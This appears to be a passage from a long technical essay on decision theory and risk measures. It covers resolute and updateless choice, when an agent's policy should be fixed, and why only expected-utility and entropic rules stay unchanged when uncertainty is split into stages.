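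The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990 under the name *resolute choice*. It avoids an argument for the *independence* axiom, the part of expected utility theory that Gul's agent violates in the Allais example. The axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers any chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is the same. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the argument, in which Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must obey independence if it always carries out its plans and considers only what can still happen at each decision point. A resolute agent carries out its plans but drops the other condition. Carrying out its plans is enough to stop a trader from profiting by getting it to switch halfway.

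Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, objects to that condition too. In a 2022 comment that the essay quotes, he says that every known argument for utility theory assumes that an agent stops caring about the worlds where its observation came out differently. An *updateless* agent continues to care about those worlds.

Garrabrant gives the example of a couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and if those were the only options they would choose Boston, because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like even more. Since Bob does so well if he gets the job, they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't. This violates independence, because the chance of California has reversed their ranking of the other two cities.

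A trader might wait until the job falls through and then try to charge the couple a penny to switch to Boston. They refuse, because they still give weight to the world where Bob got the job and so are content with Atlanta. One could object that "Atlanta after Bob had a fair chance" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", so independence still holds. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that if outcomes can include anything, no behaviour could violate the axiom.

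An updateless agent can still maximize expected utility. In the first version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, judged by the beliefs it had before observing anything. Updatelessness can protect an agent that violates independence, but it doesn't determine which rule the agent should use to rank policies.

Ranking every policy is rarely practical. If an agent makes ten observations, each with two possible results, and chooses between two actions after each observation, it has 2,046 decision points and 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies. Jaffray looks for procedures that need far less computing by treating the agent at each decision point as a separate "Self" that can agree to limit its choices. The aim is to avoid *dominated* plans, where some other plan does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

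All the procedures begin by generating some undominated plans. The agent gives every possible case a positive weight, finds the plan with the highest weighted average by ordinary dynamic programming, and repeats this with other weights. The procedures differ in how much each Self gives up:

- *Justifiable choice*: each Self rules out actions that appear in none of these plans, and otherwise follows its own preferences. The agent never pays to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But it can still end up with a dominated plan, because successive Selves may take their actions from different plans.
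- *Unlimited cooperation*: each Self considers only continuations that belong to one of the generated plans. The final plan is never dominated, but a Self may have to accept one that it likes much less.
- *Limited cooperation*: each Self accepts a continuation only if its value is within a fixed amount of the best one that it knows it can enforce. This is more realistic for people, but there may be no plan that every Self accepts.

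A designer can program the later steps to comply, so unwilling Selves are less of a worry for a machine. But each Self still applies the agent's own rule to choose among the surviving plans. An extra decision point can therefore change the result, unless the agent ranks all its plans from the start.

### Whether sticking to the plan is rational

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends expected utility by showing that agents who violate it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, even when they know the whole situation in advance. Resolute choice is a common reply, so Gustafsson examines six ways of being resolute and rejects them all. The Allais agent is a good test case because it planned to gamble, but a fresh evaluation when it reaches the choice would favour the sure 3000.

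The agent might gamble even though it now prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because that preference already takes in everything the agent cares about, and the agent's reason for making the plan has gone. Or the agent might have changed its preference when it made the plan. But if an agent has to drop its original preferences to avoid a loss, that suggests there was something wrong with them. Or making the plan might have left the agent unable to deviate, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. That kind of commitment is an extra option that the original problem need not include. If the problem does include it, an exploiter can make it too expensive to use.

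The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans. Some writers describe this as a second-order preference, but Gustafsson argues that it belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, where "gambling as planned" is a different outcome from "gambling". Gustafsson then asks why the agent should care, since having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. Wanting to avoid a loss that is already unavoidable is also a mistake about sunk costs. Finally, the agent might keep to its plan only if it doesn't prefer to deviate, but this doesn't help here because it does prefer to deviate.

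*On The Independence Axiom* gives the best reply to Gustafsson's argument, in a discussion with the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who raised it. The reply is that the agent has one unchanging preference about the whole course of events. This preference favours the planned action at every decision point, so the agent never acts against it. The preference for the sure 3000 appears only if we ask how the agent would value the remaining options on their own.

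This reply is more convincing for a machine than for a person. Someone who has reached the choice may well feel drawn to the 3000, whatever they planned. A designer can build a program that ranks policies at the start and never re-evaluates the remaining options, so it has no present preference to act against. Gustafsson could still object that the program lets its action depend on branches that can no longer happen. A commenter on the essay similarly complains that such an agent forgoes available gains when it acts. The reply shows that the agent is consistent, but it doesn't show that those branches should matter to the agent.

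The essay's main example, a gambler who maximizes the long-run growth of wealth, doesn't help much with this. The essay treats the gambler as resolute, but the commenter who made the complaint about money points out that agents who obey independence can be described as sticking to their plans too. The essay would need a case where the gambler's plan conflicts with a fresh evaluation, and it doesn't give one.

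### Design, deployment or the latest prompt

Evaluating a whole policy still depends on one fact about staging, the time the policy starts. One commenter on the essay dislikes resolute choice because it requires a special "time of strategy fixing", which is easy to find only in toy worlds that begin when the game does.

Suppose that when engineers design the Allais agent, there is a 1/3 chance that a customer will deploy it in an office where the choice can arise. Once it is there, the choice has a 3/4 chance of arising. The agent's policy then depends on where it starts.

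| Starting point | Chance of facing the choice | Value of planning to take the 3000 | Value of planning to gamble | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1/4 | 429 | 444 | Gamble |
| Deployment | 3/4 | 1800 | 1714 | Take the 3000 |
| Latest prompt | 1 | 3000 | 2667 | Take the 3000 |

An agent values the two plans equally when its chance of facing the choice is exactly 1/2. If it starts with a lower chance, it gambles, and if it starts with a higher one, it takes the 3000.

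An advantage of starting at design is that later users can't change the starting date. But a language model has no single moment of design. It could be when engineers choose the training data, when the main training ends or when fine-tuning ends, and the model's expectations differ at each. An early start also means relying on early beliefs. William MacAskill, in a passage quoted by the researcher Abram Demski, objects to judging choices by the beliefs an agent had before the problem began. By that standard, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones should still choose avocado after tasting both and preferring hummus.

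Whole-policy evaluation can handle this example, because the best policy from the start would have been to taste both and then choose accordingly. It can't handle cases where the agent learns something it had never conceived of. *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with these by letting the agent revise its starting beliefs when it becomes aware of new possibilities, and then reconsider its commitments in light of them. This is sensible, but the agent has to apply its rule again each time. The designer then has to distinguish a new possibility from ordinary evidence about an old one, and anyone who can introduce the agent to a new possibility can make it re-evaluate.

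Deployment looks like a reasonable compromise because by then the agent knows who its customer is and what its job is, but operators restart agents, move them to new servers and update them, sometimes every week. If each update counts as a new deployment, routine maintenance can change the agent's choice from gambling to taking the 3000.

Starting the evaluation at the latest prompt is simplest for a language model, which may have no memory of anything earlier. But an agent that chooses a new policy at every prompt isn't committed to any of them, and behaves like Gagne and Dayan's fixed agent, which abandoned its plan when it reached B. Users could also change its policy by choosing whether to send a message just before or just after some piece of news.

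### Which mathematical facts the agent already knows

A date doesn't fully determine the starting point, because an agent can learn mathematics without new observations. Suppose the Allais agent will reach its choice only if two lemmas are both true, and it gives each a credence of 1/2. If neither lemma counts as known at the start, the agent plans to gamble. If both do, it takes the 3000. If only one does, the two plans tie at 1000. For a language model, it may be unclear which case applies, since the model might recognise a lemma in one wording but have to work it out in another.

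*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented policy selection as a promising direction for research on ideal decision procedures, along with *logical counterfactuals*, which concern what would happen if a logical fact were different. A standard puzzle involves both. A reliable predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for 100. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent 1000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Before calculating the digit, an agent that maximizes expected payoff values the policy of paying at 450. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, paying only loses it 100.

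An agent that is updateless about logical facts pays even after it has calculated the digit. Demski (2017) gets this behaviour from a logical inductor in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses the inductor's early beliefs to choose a policy, a program that turns the inductor's later beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy. The agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in the short first run.

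The result depends on how short that run is. A shorter run covers easier digits, but its beliefs are cruder, so the agent takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose the length. According to Demski, a problem looks different at each level of computing power, and none of these views is uniquely correct. *Predictable Exploration* describes the same two-step method and considers adding more steps in which the agent decides how to decide, but this still leaves the question of "what's the earliest stage which we are OK giving power?" A commenter on Demski's proposal suggests letting an even earlier run choose how to use the early one, but then the length of that earlier run has to be chosen too.

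Demski became more critical in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, so an updateless agent should choose its policy before thinking much. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be poor, and to keep the agent from committing too soon, they would at least have to reflect this. Demski still favours being updateless about observations but doubts that it makes sense for logical facts, and is uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

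The presence of other agents gives an agent more reason to choose its policy early. If one agent can commit before another, the other has to adapt, so each has a reason to choose while it knows as little as possible. Demski describes this as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Soto, who wrote *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts in the discussion of it that updatelessness is right for an agent that only wants to do well as judged by its starting beliefs. But Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs and fail to coordinate.

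Demski suggests that an agent could learn when to be updateless instead of relying on a fixed set of starting beliefs. It would then need a way to tell when to stop honouring a deal like the one about π. One tentative suggestion, from the discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT*, is that the agent should stop on the day it would have learned the digit anyway, had the predictor never appeared. That day would come sooner if the agent had a faster processor.

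## How finer stages change the value, and which rules are unaffected

Sensor readings, tokens and computations can all be divided into smaller pieces, so none of these definitions firmly limits how many stages a gamble can have. With two coins, the ticket's value to Gul's agent falls only from 1/7 to 1/9. With many stages, the effect can be far larger, and it depends on the pattern in which the news arrives as well as the number of stages.

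### Many hurdles or many tries

Suppose the ticket pays 1 if it clears n equally difficult hurdles. The overall chance of winning is still 1/4, so the chance of clearing any one hurdle is q = (1/4)^(1/n). With n = 2, q is 1/2 and we have the two-coin ticket again.

Failing at a hurdle leaves the agent with nothing. Gul's rule therefore multiplies the value of whatever lies beyond the hurdle by q / (1 + β(1 − q)), and the agent does this n times:

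value = (q / (1 + β(1 − q)))ⁿ

When n is large, the chance of failing at one hurdle is about c/n, where c is the natural logarithm of 4. Each hurdle then multiplies the value by about 1 − (1 + β)c/n, so the product over all n hurdles approaches e^(−(1 + β)c) = (1/4)^(1 + β), which is 1/16 when β = 1. With many small hurdles, Gul's agent therefore behaves as if failures came 1 + β times as often.

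Suppose instead that the holder gets n tries and needs to succeed only once. Each try fails with probability s = (3/4)^(1/n), so the overall chance of winning is again 1/4. Each try multiplies the gap between the ticket's value and 1 by (1 + β)s / (1 + βs). As n grows, the ticket's value approaches 1 − (3/4)^(1/(1 + β)). With β = 1, that is about 0.134, only slightly less than the single-stage value.

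| Number of stages | Must clear every hurdle | Must succeed in one try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.135 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.134 |
| Limit | 0.0625 | 0.134 |

All rows of the table have the same final probabilities and the same maximum number of stages. A designer who knows only how many stages a gamble has can't tell how much value it will lose.

### Credence that rises and falls

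News can also be mixed. Suppose the agent's credence that the ticket will win starts at 1/4 and moves up or down by 1/4, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 1. This is the *gambler's ruin* problem, in which a gambler starts with one chip, bets one chip at a time on fair coin flips, and stops with four chips or none. The credence still has a 1/4 chance of reaching 1.

This process has no last stage to work backwards from, since the credence could wander between 1/4 and 3/4 for any length of time. But the values at the different levels have to fit together. Write V(k) for the ticket's value when the credence is k steps above 0. It must equal Gul's value for a fair flip between the two neighbouring levels:

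V(k) = (V(k + 1) + (1 + β)V(k − 1)) / (2 + β)

Rearranging gives V(k + 1) − V(k) = (1 + β)(V(k) − V(k − 1)). With β = 1, each step up is worth twice as much as the step below it, so the values of the four steps between 0 and 1 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8. These add up to 15, and the agent starts one step up, so the ticket is worth 1/15, or about 0.067.

If the steps are 1/8, there are eight of them, and their worths run from 1 to 128 and add up to 255. The agent starts two steps up, so the ticket is worth (1 + 2)/255 = 1/85, or about 0.012. With steps of 1/16, it is worth 1/4369. In general, with N steps between 0 and 1, the value is

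((1 + β)^(N/4) − 1) / ((1 + β)^N − 1)

For any positive β, this shrinks to zero as N grows, so when N is large the agent would sell a one-in-four chance of the prize for almost nothing.

With steps of 1/8, the credence takes 12 flips on average to settle. Twelve hurdles would leave the ticket worth about 0.072, six times as much as under the random walk, because the losses add up differently. Doubling the number of hurdles roughly halves the loss at each one, so the total loss levels off. Halving the steps of the random walk also halves the loss per flip, but it quadruples the number of flips, so the total loss keeps growing. A fixed β can't prevent this, but making β smaller as the steps shrink might.

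A negative β has the opposite effect. With β = −1/2, an agent that prefers to learn the outcome in stages values the ticket at 8/15 with steps of 1/4 and at 64/85 with steps of 1/8. As the steps get finer, the amount it would pay approaches the full prize, even though its chance of winning is only one in four.

This also happens under rules other than Gul's. Dillenberger shows that, for a broad class of preferences, any one-stage lottery has a multistage version with the same final probabilities whose value is as close as we like to that of getting the worst prize for sure. Among the computations discussed earlier, checking a proof line by line is something like a row of hurdles, since one false line invalidates the proof. Weighing conflicting evidence is closer to the random walk, so an agent doing that has much more to lose from recording its credence often.

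### Why expected utility is unaffected

An expected-utility agent with utility function u has the certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(x)]). It converts prizes to utilities, averages them, and converts the average back to an amount of money or reward. If it works recursively, it starts from the last stage, converts that stage's average utility back to an amount, and then converts the amount to a utility again for the stage before. These two conversions cancel, leaving only the averaging, and the overall average is the same however the uncertainty is divided into stages.

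With square-root utility, the ticket has expected utility 1/4 in one stage, so its certainty equivalent is 1/16. In two stages, the second coin is worth (1/2)² = 1/4, which has utility 1/2. The first coin therefore has expected utility 1/4, and the ticket is again worth 1/16. Gul's agent happens to reach the same value with very many hurdles. Unlike Gul's agent, the square-root agent also values the ticket at 1/16 when its credence follows the random walk.

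The *entropic certainty equivalent* comes from exponential utility:

value = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θx)]

A higher θ means more caution. The rule approaches the plain average as θ approaches 0 and the worst case as θ grows without limit. With θ = 1, the one-stage ticket is worth −log(3/4 + e⁻¹/4), or about 0.172. For the two-coin ticket, the second coin is worth −log(1/2 + e⁻¹/2), or about 0.380. The first coin is then worth −log(1/2 + e^(−0.380)/2), which is again about 0.172.

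Lacker (2015), in *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences*, helps explain why splitting a stage doesn't change the value under the entropic rule. He pairs each measure of risk that depends only on final probabilities with a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and links chain rules for divergences to forms of time consistency. The entropic rule is paired with the KL divergence. By its chain rule, the divergence between two distributions over the whole process equals the divergence for the first stage plus the average divergence for what follows, so the total stays the same when a stage is split in two.

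### The same formula for an agent with limited resources

The entropic formula also appears in a theory of agents that can't examine all their options. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reject the idea that such an agent should reason about the cost of its own reasoning, because this leads to the regress described earlier. Their agent instead starts with prior probabilities Q for its choices and shifts them towards better ones, paying for the shift in proportion to the KL divergence. A problem with utilities U(x) is then worth

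(1/α) log Σ Q(x) exp(αU(x))

The number α measures how much control the agent has. A large positive α gives nearly the best available utility, α near 0 gives the average, and a large negative α gives nearly the worst. With α = −θ, the value is the entropic certainty equivalent.

Ortega and colleagues show that the value doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the choices. If each option x splits into several sub-options, and the utility of x is their certainty equivalent, the sum inside the logarithm is the same with or without the split. The effort of choosing also stays the same. Their agent draws candidates at random from Q and accepts each with a probability that depends on its utility. The expected number of draws depends only on that sum, α and the agent's target. By this reasoning, a language model that followed the theory could choose a response all at once or word by word without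 changing the choice's value.

This holds only if α is the same at every level. When Ortega and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of decisions, they let each point in the decision tree have its own α, so that one tree can contain the agent's choices, pure chance and opponents. The value can then depend on the stages again. If α is −1 at the first coin and −2 at the second, the ticket is worth about 0.132, compared with 0.172 when α is −1 at both and 0.122 when it is −2 at both. Ortega and colleagues can convert any such tree into one with a single α, but only by changing the rewards. A designer who uses different values of α for choice and chance therefore still has to know which points in the tree are choices and which are chance.

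### Two requirements that leave one family of rules

In the entropic and square-root examples, the agent obeys both recursion and reduction. A designer might hope to find a rule outside expected utility that does so too. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, show that there is none, under these assumptions:

- Time consistency: the agent's value for a gamble now equals its value now for the amount the gamble will be worth to it at any later stage. This is recursion.
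- Law invariance: the starting value depends only on the final probabilities. This is reduction.
- Monotonicity and relevance: a gamble that always pays at least as much is worth at least as much, and any chance of a loss, however small, gives an otherwise empty gamble a negative value.
- Cash invariance: adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the value by exactly that amount, and a gamble that always pays nothing is worth nothing.
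- Rich information: every stage can bring fresh news with any distribution whatever.

Only the entropic rules, with the same θ at every stage, satisfy all of these conditions. They include the average, the worst case and, for negative θ, rules that seek risk. If we drop cash invariance and strengthen the monotonicity and continuity conditions, the rules that satisfy them are exactly the certainty equivalents of expected utility.

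Square-root utility is not cash-invariant. The ticket is worth 0.0625 to an agent with nothing else, but about 0.218 to an agent that already has 1 unit for sure. A square-root agent that collects rewards therefore has to remember how much it has collected so far, whereas an entropic agent doesn't.

Segal's theorem linked recursion and reduction to expected utility, but it used the same rule at both stages. Kupper and Schachermayer let the agent use a different rule at each stage and prove that the rules must match. They need consistency under only one fixed filtration, whereas Gerber's earlier result on insurance premiums required it under every way of dividing the information. A designer therefore can't avoid the theorem by fixing one list of stages, as long as those stages can reveal rich enough information.

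Kupper and Schachermayer's proof uses small coin tosses like those in the random walk. Each toss adds or subtracts ε and includes a sure amount that makes the agent indifferent to tossing. Repeating such tosses and stopping at the right moment can approximate any bounded gamble. So if only final probabilities matter, the agent's attitude to these small tosses determines its value for everything else.

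Gul's agent can't meet this requirement. With β = 1, it values a coin of ±ε at −ε/3. An entropic agent would assign the same value if its θ were about 0.72/ε, which is 7.2 for a coin of ±0.1 and 72 for a coin of ±0.01, so no single θ fits both. As the coins shrink, the matching θ grows without limit and the entropic rule approaches the worst case, which is also why the ticket is worthless under the finest random walk.

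### Two stages are enough

The original theorem assumes infinitely many stages. In July 2026, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre proved that two suffice (*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*). Their argument has four steps.

1. If a gamble has nothing to do with the news at the first stage, the agent values it the same after that news as before. Otherwise, two gambles with the same final probabilities would get different values.
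2. A chance of several lotteries is therefore worth the same as the same chance of their certainty equivalents, with a single rule for both stages.
3. Apart from the worst case, a classic theorem by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti then gives the rule the form u⁻¹(E[u(x)]).
4. Cash invariance means that adding m to every prize can only stretch and shift the utility scale, so u(x + m) = a(m)u(x) + b(m). Only linear and exponential functions do this.

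Merging all the stages after the first into one extends the two-stage theorem to longer horizons. The two stages must still allow any distribution of news, so a pair of fair coins wouldn't be enough. But the theorem can apply to an agent without thousands of sensor readings. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) treats the same question in continuous time.

### What the entropic rule costs

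The entropic rule is stage-invariant, but it has drawbacks. With θ = 1, the ticket is worth 0.172 if the prize is 1, but only 0.288 if the prize is 100. No prize can raise the value above −log(3/4), or about 0.288, because the ticket has a 3/4 chance of winning nothing. The agent's caution also depends on the units of reward. If the designer switches from dollars to cents without adjusting θ, the agent becomes much more cautious.

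This violates positive homogeneity, one of the six axioms that Majumdar and Pavone propose for robots. In the entropic family, only the average and the worst case satisfy that axiom. Someone who wants all six axioms plus recursion and reduction must therefore choose between ignoring risk and considering only the worst outcome.

A less drastic option is to require less consistency. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) surveys several weaker conditions. The weakest require only that the agent accept a gamble today if it will accept it tomorrow whatever happens, and likewise for rejection. Kupper and Schachermayer mention Weber's result that these weaker conditions lead to a wider family, called shortfall risk measures.

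Gul's rule with linear utility belongs to that family if the agent reduces every lottery before valuing it. Suppose the ticket will be worth at least m to the agent however the first coin lands. Then on each branch, elation relative to m is at least as large as the weighted disappointment. The same is therefore true of the whole ticket, so it is worth at least m now. This agent can still abandon a plan, as it did in the Allais example, but it never turns down a gamble that it is certain to want tomorrow. That may be enough for a designer who mainly wants to avoid obvious contradictions.

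### What dynamic programming can optimize

Researchers in reinforcement learning have reached nearly the same family from a practical direction. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They find that the only continuous objectives dynamic programming can optimize exactly are the average total reward, exponential utility, and any objective that ranks policies in the same way as one of these.

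Planning backwards works only if the objective meets two conditions. First, the best choice in one state must not depend on what would have happened in other states. This is the independence axiom again, and it leads to expected utility. Second, the best choice must not depend on the reward collected so far, which leaves only linear and exponential utility. Marthe and colleagues show that no other objectives qualify even if the agent tracks the whole distribution of rewards, as *distributional* reinforcement learning does. Tracking the distribution can help an agent learn faster or more stably, but it doesn't make backward planning exact for CVaR of the total reward.

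This doesn't contradict the methods for nested CVaR described earlier, because the theorem covers only objectives that satisfy reduction.

Dynamic programming can optimize the CVaR of the total reward if the agent's state includes the reward collected so far. The agent then plans separately for every amount it might have collected, which Marthe and colleagues note takes much more computation in practice. By contrast, there is already a modified form of Q-learning (a standard method of learning from trial and error) for exponential utility.

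An agent that discounts future rewards can still optimize the exponential utility of its discounted total, but it has to use a different θ at each step. If the designer keeps θ fixed in the recursion, the value depends on when the agent learns the result. With θ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a ticket that pays out after two steps is worth about 0.145 if the agent learns the result after one step and about 0.139 if it learns it only at the payout. An engineer who chose the entropic rule to avoid dependence on stages could therefore bring it back by adding a discount factor.

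### Letting value depend on how the news arrives

Beiglböck and colleagues think law invariance, in the form that Kupper and Schachermayer use, is too strong a requirement for an agent that learns over time. They don't conclude that everyone should use the entropic rule.

Beiglböck and colleagues find law invariance entirely natural for a gamble that resolves at once. The mathematician's list of possible worlds is only an unobservable way of representing the gamble. People can estimate the probability of each payoff from data, so a measure of risk should depend only on those probabilities. But when news arrives over time, the final probabilities don't show when the holder learns the result. Two gambles can both pay 1 with probability p, even if one holder learns the result at the first stage and the other learns nothing until the second. Law invariance requires both gambles to have the same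 value at the start. Beiglböck and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption about information, and they think the theorem shows how strong it is.

They replace it with *adapted law invariance*, a weaker condition that lets the value depend on how the information arrives as well as on the final probabilities. The *adapted law* of a gamble lists the beliefs the agent might hold at each stage and how likely each one is. For the two-coin ticket, it is an even chance of holding a 1/2 chance of the prize and an even chance of holding nothing. If the first stage reveals nothing and everything resolves at the second, it is the certainty of holding a 1/4 chance of the prize. The final probabilities are identical but the adapted laws differ, so an agent may value one ticket at 1/9 and the other at 1/7. With a third stage, the adapted law becomes a distribution over such distributions, and each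 further stage adds another level.

Their main theorem is that, under time consistency, relevance, cash invariance and a mild form of continuity, a rule satisfies adapted law invariance if and only if it is a nested risk measure built from law-invariant one-step rules, which may differ from step to step. If the whole measure must also satisfy positive homogeneity and favor diversification, each step takes the worst of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Nested CVaR is the simplest case, and Gul's rule with linear utility and a positive β also qualifies. The result extends to streams of payments, provided that a known loss due one step later counts at exactly its discounted amount.

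An agent that uses the same rule at both steps values the early-news and late-news gambles equally, because each gamble resolves all its uncertainty at one stage and leaves the other empty. The values differ only if the agent uses different rules at the two steps, for example if it is more cautious at the second.

### Whether the filtration describes anything real

Both theorems are correct, and a designer has to choose between their assumptions. The choice depends on whether a filtration describes something real about the agent's situation, in which case ignoring it leaves out part of the problem. If the filtration is only a device the modeller uses, two gambles with the same final probabilities are the same gamble, and Kupper and Schachermayer's assumption is the right one.

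If an agent satisfies adapted law invariance, its values don't depend on the names of the outcomes or on news unrelated to the payoff, such as the robot's pictures of wallpaper. But the condition applies only after someone has chosen the filtration, meaning the number of stages and what the agent learns at each. It therefore doesn't require the robot's values to be the same at two frame rates.

Early news lets an agent act, as it does for the robot near a ledge, and this is the most obvious reason to call a filtration real. But it doesn't support nested rules in particular, because acting changes the final probabilities, which an entropic agent also takes into account. The case for making value depend on the filtration has to rest on an effect that news has even when the agent can't act on it.

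Finance offers a plausible case for letting intermediate stages affect the value. A bank that gets bad news halfway through an investment may have to raise more capital at once, even if the investment later recovers. A stage-invariant rule can handle this cost if the payoffs include it, but the modeller may not be able to list every such cost, and a nested rule could then serve as a rough substitute.

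For an artificial agent, this defence supports only certain stages. If Majumdar and Pavone's agency recalculated a robot's deposit every month, the owner would have to add money each time the risk rose, which would be a reason to apply caution once a month. The robot's camera might take millions of pictures between recalculations, but the owner wouldn't have to pay anything when each one arrived.

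## Scaling risk aversion to the size of each stage

A designer who wants an agent to be cautious throughout a process, but has no good way to choose the stages, could divide the process into stages arbitrarily and make the agent less cautious at smaller stages. If the robot's camera takes four times as many pictures, the robot would apply a milder rule to each picture, so that its total caution stays about the same. The designer then has to decide how to measure the size of a stage and how much milder the rule should be for smaller ones.

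### Why caution must shrink with the square root of the time step

Pichler and Schlotter (2021), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, work out how much milder the rule should be for financial prices. They use the binomial model, in which a stock's price moves up or down by a small percentage at each time step. Up and down moves partly cancel, so the typical movement over n steps grows only with the square root of n. The model makes each move proportional to √Δt, where Δt is the length of a step, so that the stock's yearly volatility is the same for any number of steps.

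At each step, a cautious investor values the stock by *mean semi-deviation*, which here is the average of the possible next prices minus λ times the average shortfall below it. This has the same effect as replacing the chance p of a rise with a lower one:

p̃ = p(1 − λ(1 − p))

When the steps are short, p is close to 1/2, so λ = 0.1 turns a fair coin into one that comes up heads 47.5 per cent of the time. The random moves partly cancel, but this bias adds up because it is always in the same direction. With λ fixed, each step lowers the value by an amount proportional to √Δt. The number of steps is proportional to 1/Δt, so the total reduction grows in proportion to 1/√Δt.

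Suppose the stock costs 100, interest rates are zero and volatility is 20 per cent a year. The table shows what the investor would pay today to receive the stock in a year, with Δt in years.

| How often the investor applies the rule | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1√Δt |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 99 | 99 |
| Every month | 97 | 99 |
| Every trading day | 85 | 99 |
| Every trading minute | 4 | 99 |

If λ is fixed, an investor who applies the rule every minute would refuse to pay 5 for a stock whose expected price a year from now is 100. If λ is instead proportional to √Δt, where Δt is the length of a step, the reduction at each step is proportional to Δt, and the total reduction is nearly the same however often the investor applies the rule.

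### What remains when the steps are very short

Pichler and Schlotter generalize this to *divisible* families of risk measures, which have one member for each length of step. A divisible family meets two conditions. The first is that, as Δt shrinks,

ρ(√Δt · W) / Δt → s

Here ρ is the risk measure for a step of length Δt, W is a standard normal random variable, and s is a constant. The risk penalty for one step's noise must therefore shrink in proportion to the step's length. The second condition limits the penalty for any gamble with mean zero to a constant times √Δt times the gamble's spread. Mean semi-deviation meets both conditions if λ is proportional to √Δt. The plain average meets them with s = 0.

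As the steps shrink, the recursion turns into an equation for the value V. For a buyer, it is

V_t + bV_x + ½σ²V_xx − s|σV_x| = rV

The random quantity x, such as a stock price, drifts at rate b with volatility σ. The interest rate is r, and subscripts stand for rates of change. The first three terms give the average rate at which V changes, and they also appear in the equation for an investor who ignores risk. The extra term, s|σV_x|, subtracts s times the volatility of V. For someone buying the stock, this is equivalent to lowering its average yearly return by sσ. In the table, s is 0.05 and σ is 20 per cent, so the reduction is one percentage point. Pichler and Schlotter interpret s as a *Sharpe ratio*, the extra return an investor gets for each unit of volatility.

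The risk measure affects this equation only through s, but s can depend on how the noise in each small step is distributed. With λ = 0.1√Δt, s is about 0.04 if each step's noise follows a bell curve and 0.05 if each step is a coin flip. Pichler and Schlotter trace this difference to a known discontinuity in such risk measures. So scaling λ doesn't completely remove the effect of the stages. The sum of a thousand quick coin flips nearly follows a bell curve. An investor who applies the rule after every flip therefore deducts about a quarter more in total than one who applies it after every thousand, even though both scale λ correctly.

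### The ticket with scaled caution

The earlier random walk, in which the agent's credence changes in moves of 1/N, is a binomial model of belief. With β fixed, it left the ticket worth almost nothing to Gul's agent. The standard deviation of each move is 1/N, so the counterpart of square-root scaling is β = c/N for some constant c. As N grows, (1 + c/N)^N approaches e^c, and the ticket's value approaches

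(e^(c/4) − 1) / (e^c − 1)

With c = 1, this is about 0.165.

The designer still has to choose c, which amounts to choosing β for one reference size of stage. Setting c = 1 gives β = 1/4 when the moves are 1/4. Getting β = 1 for moves of that size requires c = 4, and the value then approaches 0.032. The limit also depends on the shape of the moves. If each stage combines many tiny flips and c = 1, the value approaches 0.181 instead of 0.165.

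The same scaling removes the agent's caution if the ticket has to clear N hurdles.

| N | β = 1/N | Random walk with moves of 1/N | N hurdles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.214 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.168 | 0.230 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.247 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.165 | 0.250 |

With β fixed, the loss from the random walk kept growing as the moves got smaller, while the loss from the hurdles levelled off. Shrinking β in proportion to 1/N therefore keeps the random walk's loss steady but makes the hurdles' loss disappear. Shrinking it in proportion to 1/√N instead would only slow the return to 1/4.

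### Sudden news needs separate treatment

This is a serious problem for the helicopter example that Du and colleagues used to argue for nested CVaR, because a crash is sudden. Suppose the chance of a crash in an hour's flight is 1 per cent, spread evenly over the hour. If the hour is one stage, that chance counts as 10 per cent under CVaR at level 0.1. If every second is a stage, it counts as about 9.6 per cent under nested CVaR at the same level. The number of stages therefore hardly matters, and there is nothing for scaling to correct.

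Suppose the designer scales the caution anyway. One divisible choice is a weighted average of the plain average and CVaR, with a weight of √Δt on CVaR and Δt measured in hours. With one-second stages, that weight is 1/60, and the helicopter acts as if the chance of a crash were only about 1.15 per cent. This scaling removes nearly all the caution about the crash, the event that justified using CVaR.

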